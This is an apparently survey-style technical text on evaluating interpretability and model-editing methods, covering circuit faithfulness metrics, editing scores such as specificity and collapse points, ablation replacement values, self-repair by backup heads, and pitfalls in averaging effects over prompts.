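The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1, and zero is best.

Mueller and colleagues separate CPR from CMD because researchers had used "faithfulness" for two different goals. One is to find the components that make a model good at a task. Components that work against the task can then be ignored, and CPR rewards circuits that leave them out. The other goal is to explain what the model actually does, which requires both kinds of component. CMD suits this goal because it penalises a circuit for outperforming the model.

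The best method on average was a form of attribution patching that averages gradients over several points between the original and counterfactual inputs. On the name prompts in Gemma-2-2B, it had a CPR of 3.70 and a CMD of 0.04. These scores must come from different circuits, since a CPR of 3.70 means that faithfulness averages 3.70, while a CMD of 0.04 means that it averages between about 0.96 and 1.04. Mueller and colleagues kept the connections with the highest estimated effects for CPR, which leaves out the harmful ones, and those with the largest estimated effects in either direction for CMD.

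Random circuits get a CPR of about 0.25 and a CMD of about 0.75 on most tasks. The calculation gives these values if faithfulness is 0 for every circuit up to half the network and 1 for the complete network, because the area under the straight line between the last two points is 0.25. A CPR of 0.26 is therefore no evidence that a method works. Circuit size also has a linear scale, so sizes below 1% make up only a hundredth of the range. A method that finds a faithful circuit with 0.1% of the connections scores almost the same as one that needs 1%, although the smaller circuit would be much easier to understand.

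The two metrics can rank methods differently. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports new entries to the benchmark, including one that discarded connections whose estimated effects changed sign between samples of the data. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1-8B, this entry had a higher CPR than the gradient-averaging method (1.22 against 1.05) but a much worse CMD (0.45 against 0.14).

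### Choosing between circuits

A better score on either metric does not guarantee that a circuit behaves more like the model. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits found by automated search for four tasks in pretrained language models. It checked whether the circuit with higher faithfulness in each pair also gave better answers on new prompts. "Better" meant agreeing more often with the full model, including its mistakes, on three of the tasks, and completing a range of years correctly on the fourth.

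Faithfulness ranked the worse circuit higher in 16.4% of pairs when measured by logit difference, 17.6% by difference in probability and 18.0% by KL divergence. Most of these errors are probably minor. With KL divergence, the higher-ranked circuit in these pairs was only about one to two percentage points worse on average. With 100 test prompts per task, some gaps of that size must be noise, and others may come from flips between nearly tied answers.

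The errors of the three metrics also overlap. Geng and colleagues repeated the comparisons with other replacement values, for 15,948 comparisons in total. In 1,354 (8.5%), all three metrics ranked the worse circuit higher, and in 144 of these it was worse by at least five percentage points. Any distortion from the replaced activations affects every metric computed from the same runs, so agreement among these metrics is weaker evidence than agreement between separate experiments.

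## Scores for weight edits

A weight edit should change one behaviour and leave the rest alone, so describing how well it worked takes at least three numbers. Suppose an edit aims to make a model complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Paris":

- **Efficacy:** whether the model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit.
- **Generalization:** whether it gives the new answer to rephrasings, such as "The Colosseum is located in".
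- **Specificity**, also called locality: whether its answers to other prompts, such as "The Pantheon is in", stay the same.

A bad edit can look perfect if efficacy, generalization or specificity is left out. A model that answers "Paris" to everything has perfect efficacy and generalization. A model that gives the new answer only to the exact wording of the edit can have perfect efficacy and specificity. An edit that does nothing has perfect specificity.

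### CounterFact and ZsRE

Most papers test editors, the methods that compute weight edits, on two datasets. CounterFact contains false facts to write into a model, and ZsRE contains factual questions. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) restates the usual formulas, in which each score is the share of prompts that meet a condition. Below, $o^*$ is the new answer, $o$ is the original answer, and $a$ is the dataset's answer to an unrelated question.

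| Score | Prompts $x$ | CounterFact | ZsRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | the edit prompt | $P(o^* \mid x) > P(o \mid x)$ | top answer is $o^*$ |
| Generalization | rephrasings | $P(o^* \mid x) > P(o \mid x)$ | top answer is $o^*$ |
| Specificity | other subjects or questions | $P(o \mid x) > P(o^* \mid x)$ | top answer is $a$ |

CounterFact compares the probabilities of two answers, while ZsRE checks the top answer. For one-token answers, the CounterFact condition depends only on the sign of the difference between the two logits, so other answers don't affect it. Suppose an edit meant to move another landmark from Rome to Paris also changes the model's top answer for the Pantheon from "Rome" to "Athens". The specificity score is unaffected as long as "Rome" is still more probable than "Paris".

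Both datasets also count a narrow success the same as a decisive one. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, used a graded alternative, the rewrite score. If $p$ and $p'$ are the probabilities of the new answer before and after the edit, it is

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p' - p}{1 - p}$$

An edit that raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.51 scores 0.5. For neighbouring facts, the score is 1 − (absolute change in the same probability / largest possible change).

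### Combined scores

Liu, Zhu and colleagues summarise the three CounterFact scores by their harmonic mean. With an efficacy of 0.99, a generalization of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.40, this is

$$\frac{3}{1/0.99 + 1/0.95 + 1/0.40} = 0.66$$

The arithmetic mean is 0.78. The harmonic mean penalises the weak score more heavily, but neither average shows which score is weak. The same two averages also describe an editor with an efficacy of 0.40 and a specificity of 0.99, which fails on most of its edits but does little damage.

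Averages also need to be compared with the unedited model's. Before any edits, Llama-3-8B scored 7.2%, 9.4% and 89.8% on CounterFact, a harmonic mean of about 12%. After 20,877 successive edits with MEMIT, a common editor that changes MLP matrices in several layers, it scored 51.0%, 51.0% and 49.0%, a harmonic mean of 50%. But after a similar number of MEMIT edits, the model's scores on ZsRE were all below 1%, so MEMIT had wrecked the model.

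A model gets this 50% by ignoring the prompt. If it always gives the same one of the two answers the higher probability, every success on efficacy is a failure on specificity, so the two scores add up to 100%, as they do here. The harmonic mean of such a model's scores can't exceed about 51%. A CounterFact score near 50% is therefore a sign that the model has collapsed, rather than that the editor was partly successful.

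The arithmetic mean has a different problem, because high scores on some measures can make up for very low scores on others. In *KLOD*, Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) averaged efficacy, generalization, locality and performance on general benchmarks. On CounterFact, the unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 41, higher than four of the eight editors they tested, because it had perfect locality and undamaged abilities. An editor based on fine-tuning scored 50 with a locality of only 1.9%. The harmonic mean of its four scores would be 7.

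### The problem with correct answers

Specificity is supposed to measure whether an edit preserved the model's behaviour, but the usual formulas compare the edited model's outputs with a dataset's answers. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, January 2026) raises three objections to this. The model may not have known the dataset's answer before the edit, or may have worded it differently. The score can also reward fluency instead of knowledge, and a yes-or-no criterion misses changes that don't cross its threshold.

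They tested the first two objections on unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 2,000 specificity questions from ZsRE. Another language model judged 33% of Llama's responses consistent with the dataset. Of those, 0.5% matched the dataset's wording.

ZsRE results therefore usually use a more lenient score, the share of the correct answer's tokens that the model ranks first under teacher forcing, where it is given the correct preceding tokens. A model given "Massachusetts Institute of" can predict "Technology" without any information about where someone works. The unedited model got 40.6% of tokens right on the questions it could answer and 37.6% on those it couldn't, so this score hardly depends on whether the model can answer the question.

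On CounterFact, the model preferred the correct answer to the alternative in 97.6% of the consistent cases and 81.2% of the inconsistent ones. Liu, Xu and colleagues attribute the 81.2% to fluency. Partial knowledge could also explain some of it, since a model may favour the right answer over one particular wrong answer even if it wouldn't produce the right answer unprompted.

They then varied how hard MEMIT tries to preserve other facts. MEMIT changes a weight matrix $W$ by the $\Delta$ that minimises

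$$\sum_i \|(W+\Delta)k_i - m_i\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j \|\Delta k_j\|^2$$

The vectors $k_i$ are the matrix's inputs for the facts to edit, $m_i$ are outputs that would produce the new answers, and $k_j$ are inputs for other facts. A larger $\lambda$ protects the other facts more. The table shows results after 2,000 simultaneous edits. The KL divergence from the unedited model and the share of unchanged top tokens are both computed for the first token after an unrelated prompt.

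| $\lambda$ | CounterFact specificity | KL | Same top token | ZsRE specificity (tokens) | KL | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 89.3% | 0 | 100% | 38.5% | 0 | 100% |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7% | 0.015 | 95.4% | 39.4% | 0.046 | 82.6% |
| 15,000 | 87.7% | 0.431 | 76.8% | 43.4% | 0.659 | 43.6% |
| 150 | 87.1% | 0.552 | 74.1% | 42.9% | 1.032 | 29.4% |

In the last row, the edits changed the top token on 71% of the unrelated ZsRE questions, yet specificity was higher than before the edits. On CounterFact, specificity varied by less than three points across a 10,000-fold range of $\lambda$.

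### Comparing with the unedited model

Liu, Xu and colleagues propose replacing correct answers with the unedited model's own output. One of their measures is the KL divergence in the table. The other is the overlap between the $k$ highest-ranked tokens before and after the edit, $S_k$ and $S_k^*$:

$$\text{overlap}_k = \frac{|S_k \cap S_k^*|}{k}$$

For $k = 1$, the average overlap is one minus the flip rate. A larger $k$ also detects when a runner-up is replaced, but not when the runners-up only change in order or probability.

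Both measures ranked every setting of $\lambda$ correctly. The test somewhat favours them, because the penalty that $\lambda$ controls also measures change from the unedited model. The usual scores are sometimes sensitive to $\lambda$ too. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, CounterFact specificity fell from 85.5% to 68.5% over the same range and also ranked every setting correctly.

A comparison of ten editors gives further support. The editors' rankings on the two datasets had a rank correlation of 0.97 when scored by top-token overlap, 0.75 by KL divergence, and only 0.28 by exact matches with the correct answer. The correlation was −0.09 for the dataset-specific scores in the table, but a low value is less surprising there because the two scores measure different things.

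The replacement scores use only the first token of the response, so they can't distinguish a lost fact from a new way of starting the sentence. Exact matches on ZsRE rose from 0.2% to about 5% after editing, which suggests that the model learned from the edits to answer in the dataset's short format. Some of the large KL divergences on ZsRE may reflect that change in style.

### Reporting both kinds of score

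Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, report the usual specificity scores as well as the proposed replacements. Their editor, JNO, plans each edit together with related facts. AlphaEdit, one of its competitors, restricts edits to directions that should leave other facts alone. These are their results for Llama-3-8B on CounterFact:

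| Editor | Specificity | KL divergence | Top-1 overlap | Top-10 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 47.4% | 0.43 | 77.4% | 74.1% |
| AlphaEdit | 65.6% | 0.62 | 71.4% | 68.2% |
| JNO | 76.6% | 0.32 | 83.6% | 79.1% |

JNO is best on every measure, but the order of MEMIT and AlphaEdit varies across measures. This may be due to the number of edits rather than the metric, because the specificity scores come from 2,000 requests and the other columns from a sample of 200, and MEMIT deteriorates quickly as edits accumulate. JNO also refuses requests that it predicts will go wrong, about 1.5% of all requests here, and a refused edit can't damage the model. Without refusals, its KL divergence was 0.37, still the lowest.

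Huang and colleagues also point out that an edit should change some other facts. If an edit gives the United States a new president, the first lady should change too, but the capital should not. Across five editors on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, an average of 63% of the facts that should have changed with the edit changed accordingly. But the model's answers went from right to wrong for 65% of the facts that should have stayed the same. Both kinds of change count as damage when an edit is scored by its distance from the unedited model, so the prompts used to measure that distance have to exclude facts that the edit implies.

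KL divergence can measure side effects on the edited prompt itself if the calculation leaves out the new answer, which is the intended change. Jeong and colleagues removed that answer's token from both distributions and rescaled the remaining probabilities to sum to one. After 3,000 edits with their editor, KLOD, the KL divergence at the edited answers was 4.94 in full and 0.15 without the new answer. For a standard fine-tuning editor, the figures were 15.9 and 9.0. KLOD's low figure without the new answer is expected, because its training explicitly minimises that divergence.

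### Damage from many successive edits

An editor that works once may still ruin a model after a thousand edits. Liu, Zhu and colleagues measure how long an editor remains usable by its collapse point, the first checkpoint at which the harmonic mean on CounterFact is 60% or lower. This threshold is sensible because a model whose output doesn't depend on the prompt scores about 50%.

They trace the collapse to a feedback loop. Each edit enlarges the edited matrix, which makes the next edit write a larger vector, which enlarges the matrix again. Their remedy, norm-anchor scaling, rescales each new vector to the typical length for the unedited model. The table gives collapse points for Llama-3-8B with one edit at a time:

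| Editor | Collapse point | With norm-anchor scaling |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 400 edits | 1,500 edits |
| RECT | 400 edits | 1,400 edits |
| AlphaEdit | 4,000 edits | none in 20,877 edits |

A model can avoid collapse and still be damaged. After all 20,877 edits, AlphaEdit with scaling had an efficacy of 98.0%, but its specificity had fallen from 89.8% to 60.4%. On ZsRE, specificity was 32.2% after 19,086 edits, almost the same as before them. That score responds only weakly to changes in behaviour, so this is poor evidence that nothing else changed.

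General benchmarks test whether an edited model has kept its wider abilities. On five language-understanding tasks from GLUE, scores fell close to zero with the unscaled editors, typically within 4,000 edits. With scaled AlphaEdit, scores remained mostly stable through the full sequence of edits, although the score for recognising paraphrases declined noticeably.

These benchmarks can miss serious damage to individual facts. Jeong and colleagues made 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an editor called UltraEdit. The model's combined score on five tests, including school mathematics, general knowledge and translation, fell only from 62.1 to 60.8. But it kept just 6.4% of its original predictions on the locality prompts, which test facts close to the edited ones. Broad benchmarks mostly test knowledge and skills unrelated to the edits.

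Jeong and colleagues also tested up to 150,000 ZsRE edits. With KLOD, agreement with the unedited model's predictions fell from over 85% after 3,000 edits to around 60% after 150,000, while efficacy stayed near 90%. With the standard fine-tuning editor, agreement ended at roughly 30%. They count correct tokens under teacher forcing, which can overstate an edit's success. They therefore also tested free generation and found similar behaviour.

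### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

Editing a fact at the layer where the model recalls it seems natural. ROME, the predecessor of MEMIT, changes one MLP matrix, in a layer chosen by causal tracing. Causal tracing is the patching method from the GPT-2 XL experiments, with noise added to the subject. Its effect size is the share of the correct answer's probability that patching restores.

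In 2023, Hase and colleagues tested whether the size of the tracing effect predicts how well an edit works. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, used ROME to edit each one at several layers, and compared the rewrite score with the tracing effect at the same layer. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

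ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation left to predict, and much of the 94.7% may come from the last layer. But Hase and colleagues found the same pattern with other editors, models and measures of success. The high scores are also evidence against the assumption, because they show that ROME could rewrite a fact at almost any tested layer.

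Tracing results and edit success can differ because tracing and editing are different operations. Tracing finds activations that carry the old answer in the clean run. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit at any layer early enough can work by adding something that makes later layers favour the new answer, without finding or erasing the old one. Hase and colleagues brought the operations closer together by editing the model to give the correct answer even when noise is added to the subject. Tracing results then predicted edit success to some extent, but the choice of layer was still a much better predictor.

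Later work has narrowed the finding. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right, and reports that how closely tracing effects match editing success depends on the model. For one model, Dream, the rank correlation between the two across groups of layers was 0.33, because edits kept working in layers well beyond those with large tracing effects.

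*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives modest support for choosing layers by tracing. In Gemma 3, editing the traced layers gave slightly better efficacy, generalization and locality than editing the last three layers, by less than half a point each. On a harder test of generalization, the traced layers scored 75.0% and the last three 70.9%, but the traced layers had the lower matching locality score, 17.4% against 19.8%. The last layers are also a weak baseline, since ROME performs poorly there.

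Other studies choose the layer without tracing. In *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026), ROME's preset layer gave worse results on Llama-3-8B than a layer picked by a selection algorithm, and editing the neighbouring layers as well worked best. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that the same layer works best for editing most facts, and estimates which one from gradients. The results are compatible if that layer isn't ROME's preset. Trying edits at several layers on a sample of facts is a more direct way to choose the layer than tracing.

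## Replacement values and backup components

To ablate a component, a researcher has to put something in place of its output, and the choice of value can change the measured effect more than tenfold. Li and Janson ablated each of the 144 heads and 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small, one at a time, on the name prompts. They measured the KL divergence from the full model's predictions:

| Replacement value | Average KL divergence | Rank correlation with matched prompt |
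|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.59 |
| Output on a random prompt (resample) | 0.0559 | 0.83 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 0.83 |
| Output on a matched prompt with other names | 0.0296 | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 0.91 |

Taking replacement values from the matched prompt is a form of activation patching, since that prompt changes only the names. The last column shows that the replacement value also affects which components look important, especially with zero ablation.

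### The size of the perturbation

Part of the difference comes from how far each replacement moves the activation. Let $a$ be the component's output on a random input, $\mu$ its mean, and $V = \mathbb{E}\|a - \mu\|^2$ its variance, summed over dimensions. Replacing $a$ with a constant $c$ gives an expected squared change of

$$\mathbb{E}\|c - a\|^2 = V + \|c - \mu\|^2$$

because the cross term averages to zero. Mean ablation therefore has an expected squared size of $V$, the smallest possible for a constant, and zero ablation has $V + \|\mu\|^2$. Resampling replaces $a$ with an independent output $a'$. The two outputs deviate from the mean independently, so their variances add:

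$$\mathbb{E}\|a' - a\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|a' - \mu\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|a - \mu\|^2 = 2V$$

If a component's output has a variance of 1 and a mean of length 3, the expected squared size of the change to that output is 1 for mean ablation, 2 for resampling and 10 for zero ablation. Zero ablation makes the largest expected change of the three whenever the squared length of the mean exceeds the variance.

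For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the perturbation. If this held and the network's sensitivity were unrelated to the component's output, resampling would have twice the effect of mean ablation. In Li and Janson's results, the average effect of resampling is 1.4 times that of mean ablation, but a few components with large effects dominate these averages. For the median component, the effect of the optimal constant was 33% of the effect of mean ablation and 18% of the effect of resampling, which suggests that resampling has closer to twice the effect of mean ablation for typical components.

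### The case for and against resampling

The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* prefers resampling to zero and mean ablation for three reasons.

A constant replacement value may be unlike anything the component normally produces. For example, if the component's outputs lie on a circle, their mean is at the centre, where there are no outputs. Resampling always inserts a real output, but the rest of the network still carries information about the original input, so the combination may be just as unusual. Li and Janson point out that the value of one neuron can nearly always be worked out from the others in its layer. Almost any replacement therefore creates a combination that never occurred in training.

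Another objection is that replacing a module's output with a constant can have arbitrary effects on performance. Suppose a model predicts a number, and one of its modules is unimportant on the data being studied. Training never constrained what the model does when this module outputs exactly its mean, and the model happens to predict larger numbers in that case. Mean ablation then looks harmful on data where the model's predictions were already too high, and helpful where they were too low. Resampling avoids this because it only uses values that the model normally handles.

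The remaining objection is that constants remove variation the model may depend on. In the appendix's example, a model trained with dropout (random zeroing of parts of a network during training) normally uses modules M1 and M2, but switches to M3 when M2 outputs zero. Zero ablation of M2 has almost no effect. Resampling M2 does much more damage, because M2 now supplies false information and M3 stays inactive. Both results are correct. Zero ablation shows that the model can manage without M2, while resampling shows that it relies on M2's output in the clean run. Causal scrubbing tests the claim that a component's output doesn't matter, so resampling gives the relevant result.

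Resampling is less suitable for measuring how much information the component provided, because it also inserts information about another input. Li and Janson illustrate this with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies entirely on one component to distinguish them. Suppose the inputs are equally common and the classifier gives the right label a probability of 99%. Without the component's information, its best prediction would be 50% for each label, which is a KL divergence of 0.64 nats from the original prediction. Resampling has no effect when it draws the same input, but when it draws the other one, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 99% and the KL divergence is 4.50 nats. The average is therefore 2.25 nats, about 3.5 times the divergence from only losing the information.

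The same problem appears in GPT-2 small. The name prompts use several sentence structures, so resampling often replaces a word's activations with those from an unrelated word. Li and Janson found that resampling did relatively more damage on these prompts than on prompts about ranges of years, which all share one structure.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson call the loss of information "deletion" and the effect of misleading information "spoofing". Optimal ablation aims to measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible. It replaces the component's output with the constant that does the least damage:

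$$a^* = \arg\min_a \Delta(a), \qquad \Delta(a) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f_a(x)\big)\big]$$

Here $f_a$ is the model with the component's output set to $a$, and $\Delta$ is the ablation loss gap, the increase in loss measured against the full model's own predictions. No ablation that ignores the input can have a gap smaller than the minimum, $\Delta(a^*)$. Zero and mean ablation each set the output to a particular constant, so their gaps are at least $\Delta(a^*)$. Resampling draws a random value $A$ independently of the input, so its gap is the average of $\Delta(A)$, which is also at least $\Delta(a^*)$.

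A constant carries no information about the input, so the optimal constant deletes as much information as any other replacement. If another ablation has a larger effect, the excess must come from disruption rather than lost information. For the median component on the name prompts, the effect of optimal ablation was only 11% of the effect of zero ablation, so by this measure most of the effect of the usual ablations is disruption.

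Li and Janson start from the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent, because the rest of a transformer is not linear in the component's output and their score is KL divergence, not a squared distance. With a linear network and a squared distance, the mean would already be the optimal constant.

Optimal constants also make circuits look more complete. For circuits with 1,000 connections on the name prompts, overwriting the rest of the network with optimal constants gave a KL divergence 32% lower than with matched prompts, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampling.

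The separation isn't perfect. If every possible output gives later layers definite information about the input, no constant is neutral and some spoofing remains. The optimisation may also find a value that activates a mechanism the model doesn't normally use, and the effect then understates the component's role in the clean run. Li and Janson consider it unlikely that models have many dormant mechanisms, because redundancy wastes capacity. But this risk is hard to dismiss, because the name prompts are the best-known example of a task with backup components.

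### Joint effects and Shapley values

A single ablation can't reveal a redundant component, even with an ideal replacement value. Suppose a behaviour scores 1 when it works and 0 when it doesn't, and depends on two components, A and B.

| Effect | Either component suffices | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Removing A | 0 | 1 |
| Removing B | 0 | 1 |
| Removing both | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of the single effects | 0 | 2 |
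| Joint effect minus the sum | 1 | −1 |
| Shapley value of each | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If either of two components is enough to produce a behavior, ablating one at a time has no effect, so neither appears to matter. If both are needed, ablating either one has the full effect, so the two individual effects add up to twice the effect of ablating both. The sum is only correct when the components contribute independently.

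A Shapley value avoids this by averaging the extra effect of removing a component over all orders in which the components could be removed. When either component suffices, removing A has no effect if A goes first and the full effect if it goes second, so its value is half the full effect. When both are needed, removing A has the full effect if it goes first and none if it goes second, so its value is the same.

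Shapley values always add up to the joint effect and work with any replacement value. But they are the same in these two opposite cases, so they can't show whether a component has a backup. The joint effect minus the sum of the single effects does distinguish the two cases. Exact Shapley values are also impractical for large numbers of components. For example, the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have more than $10^{43}$ subsets, so researchers have to estimate the values from a sample.

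### The Hydra effect and conditional co-ablation

Self-repair is a change in later components that makes up for part of what an ablation removes. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied it on factual prompts in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They compared each layer's direct contribution to the top token's logit with the fall in that logit when they ablated the layer.

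"The Hydra Effect" found that, for most prompts and layers, ablating a layer had a smaller effect than the layer's direct contribution to the top token's logit. The effect was expected to be at least as large, because an ablation also disrupts later layers. In the paper's examples, ablating an attention layer such as layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more to the top token, while most other attention layers barely changed. Some late MLPs that normally lower the top token's logit also lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require training a network to cope with missing parts. The paper used resample ablation with 15 alternative prompts. Results varied widely between individual replacements, so a single random replacement would have been unreliable.

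*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured self-repair on the name prompts. Three heads of GPT-2 small, called name movers, copy the correct name to the output. Removing all three lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but held the backups at their clean outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers therefore lowers the logit difference by 0.28 when these backups can respond and by about 0.85 when they can't.

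Their method looks for backups by measuring each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set $S$. If $z_M$ are the logits with the components in $M$ ablated, the score for head $u$ is

$$\text{growth}(u) = \mathcal{E}\big(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_\varnothing - z_{\{u\}}\big)$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the average variance of the logit shifts, weighted by the clean probabilities. This is twice the Fisher estimate of KL divergence used for effectiveness scores. The first term is the head's conditional effect, and subtracting the second removes any importance it already had.

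Gong and colleagues prove that measuring a component only in the intact model may not be enough to identify it as a backup. A fully dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as an irrelevant component until $S$ is removed. The change in a component's logit effect after removing $S$ equals the sum of its interactions with every subset of $S$. Ablating each candidate twice, once with $S$ present and once with $S$ removed, therefore gives this sum without measuring each interaction.

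In the table, the score is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head:

| Replacement value | Single ablation | Conditional co-ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 60% | 94% |
| Mean | 75% | 97% |
| Resample | 69% | 96% |

The conditional effect without the subtraction scored 76% with zero ablation. The score was only about 40% when three other heads, whose removal did similar damage, were removed instead. The result therefore depends on removing the right heads, which the researcher has to know in advance.

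These scores are probably inflated, because Wang and colleagues originally identified the backups by removing the name movers and looking for heads that then contributed more. A broader test, covering 12 experiments on four mechanisms, compared this growth with repair measured by holding heads at their clean outputs. The rank correlation was positive in 11 experiments but averaged only 0.12. Conditional co-ablation seems useful for proposing backups, but each proposed backup still needs a direct test.

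### Compensation in the clean run

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that after an ablation, other components mostly keep doing what they were already doing, although the word "repair" suggests that they react to the damage. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried more than half of the answer. They then gradually changed each neuron's activation from its clean level to its level on a matching statement with the opposite truth value.

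As the main signal weakened, the contributions of other parts of the model changed roughly in a straight line. A backup that switches on only after a failure would stay constant at first and then change sharply. Of the 81 directions tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights, which support the answer more as the main signal weakens. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach on the name prompts followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights.

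On this view, the amount of apparent repair depends on how far an ablation moves the signal. Ahmad and colleagues express this as a dose. For a replacement value $v$, it is

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a(x') - a(x)}$$

where $a(x)$ and $a(x')$ are the activations on the two matching statements and $m$ is their midpoint. The dose is 1 in the clean run, 0 at the midpoint and −1 after a full swap. If the activations are 5 and 3, replacing the 5 with a dataset mean of 4 gives a dose of 0, while zero ablation gives −4, far beyond a full swap. If they are 4.2 and 4.0, the same mean of 4 gives a dose of −1. Mean ablation therefore removes the signal for one pair and reverses it for the other.

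The evidence is strongest for this one task. Ahmad and colleagues chose directions whose output vocabulary concerned truth or falsity, and the line holds only between the clean and swapped activations. Still, the backup heads already contributed 0.57 before Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, so those heads weren't dormant either.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found related behaviour without ablating anything. In five of seven model families, each layer in roughly the first two-thirds of the network tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between the two layers' contributions was about −0.2. Interventions showed that a layer adjusts its correction to the strength of the previous layer's output. Ablating a layer would therefore also remove some of the next layer's correction,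 making the ablation's effect smaller than the layer's direct contribution. But the pattern was absent in GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup heads there.

### Patching and ablation without repair

Patching can also show a large effect where ablation shows none, even if no component compensates for another. Khemais (2026) proves this in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* for a model whose score is a sum of separate contributions. In such a model, patching measures the difference between a component's contributions on two inputs, while zero ablation measures the size of its contribution on one of them.

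Suppose three components each contribute +1 on input A and −0.5 on input B, and a constant adds 0.5. The sign of the total determines the model's answer, and the total is 3.5 on A and −1 on B.

| Change on input B | Total | Answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | no |
| Patch one component from A | 0.5 | yes |
| Zero one component | −0.5 | no |
| Zero all three | 0.5 | yes |

Patching any one of the components changes the answer. Zeroing any one of them shows no effect, but only because the table counts changed answers. Zeroing a component still changes the total by 0.5, compared with 1.5 for patching it.

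Khemais also reports a mismatch between the effects of patching and weight removal in a small transformer trained on a synthetic recall task. Patching one MLP moved the output slightly past its value on the other input (a median of 104% of the distance) and changed 85% of the answers. Removing the corresponding directions from the weights still left 57% of the answers correct. Later components could respond to that removal, so self-repair may account for some of the remaining accuracy. Holding those components at their clean outputs, as Gong and colleagues did with the backup heads, would measure how much.

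## Averages, spread and confidence intervals over inputs

Most published effect sizes are averages over many inputs, and very different effects can have the same average. Suppose one ablation raises the loss by 0.1 nats on each of 100 prompts, while another raises it by 10 nats on one prompt and leaves the other 99 unchanged. The mean increase is 0.1 nats for both, but the medians are 0.1 and 0 nats respectively, and the maximums are 0.1 and 10.

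The best summary depends on the claim. The mean suits questions about total effect, such as how much worse a pruned model will be at predicting a large body of text. The median describes a typical input and is little affected by extreme values, but here it would not reflect the damaged prompt. A claim that a circuit or edit works on every input requires evidence from the tail, meaning a high percentile or the worst case. If the effects have different signs or fall into separate groups, a histogram is better than any single number.

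An ablation can lower one metric and raise another when both are averaged over the same prompts. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave Pythia-410M prompts with four labelled examples of a hidden rule and an unlabelled fifth. Zeroing a selected group of heads lowered the correct label's advantage in log-probability by 0.14 nats on average, but raised accuracy by 8.4 percentage points. This can happen when small shifts correct narrowly wrong answers, while large drops on other prompts lower the mean without changing any answer.

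### Ratio of averages and average of ratios

A percentage such as faithfulness, the share of the full model's score that a circuit reproduces, can be averaged in two ways. Here is an invented example with two prompts:

| Prompt | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, circuit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| Average | 2.25 | 2 | 50% |

Averaging the logit differences first and then dividing gives 2 / 2.25 = 89%. Dividing first and then averaging gives 50%. If $m_i$ is the full model's logit difference on prompt $i$, $c_i$ the circuit's, and $r_i = c_i/m_i$, then

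$$\frac{\sum_i c_i}{\sum_i m_i} = \sum_i \frac{m_i}{\sum_j m_j}\, r_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\mathbb{E}[c]}{\mathbb{E}[m]} = \mathbb{E}[r] + \frac{\text{Cov}(r, m)}{\mathbb{E}[m]}$$

The ratio of averages therefore weights each prompt by the full model's logit difference, which gives prompt A 89% of the weight. This ratio is higher than the average of ratios when the circuit does relatively better on prompts where the full model strongly favours the correct answer.

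Both calculations are legitimate, but a single prompt with a near-zero denominator can distort the average of ratios. If the full model's logit difference on one prompt is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the ratio is 20,000%, and that prompt adds 200 percentage points to an average over 100 prompts.

To classify individual heads, Wang calculated a separate ratio for each pair of prompts and kept only pairs with a denominator above 0.5 nats, which left 96 to 121 of the 200 pairs. This cutoff prevents extreme ratios but limits the result to prompts where the model responds clearly to the rule. A similar cutoff in the table above would drop prompt B and give a faithfulness of 100%.

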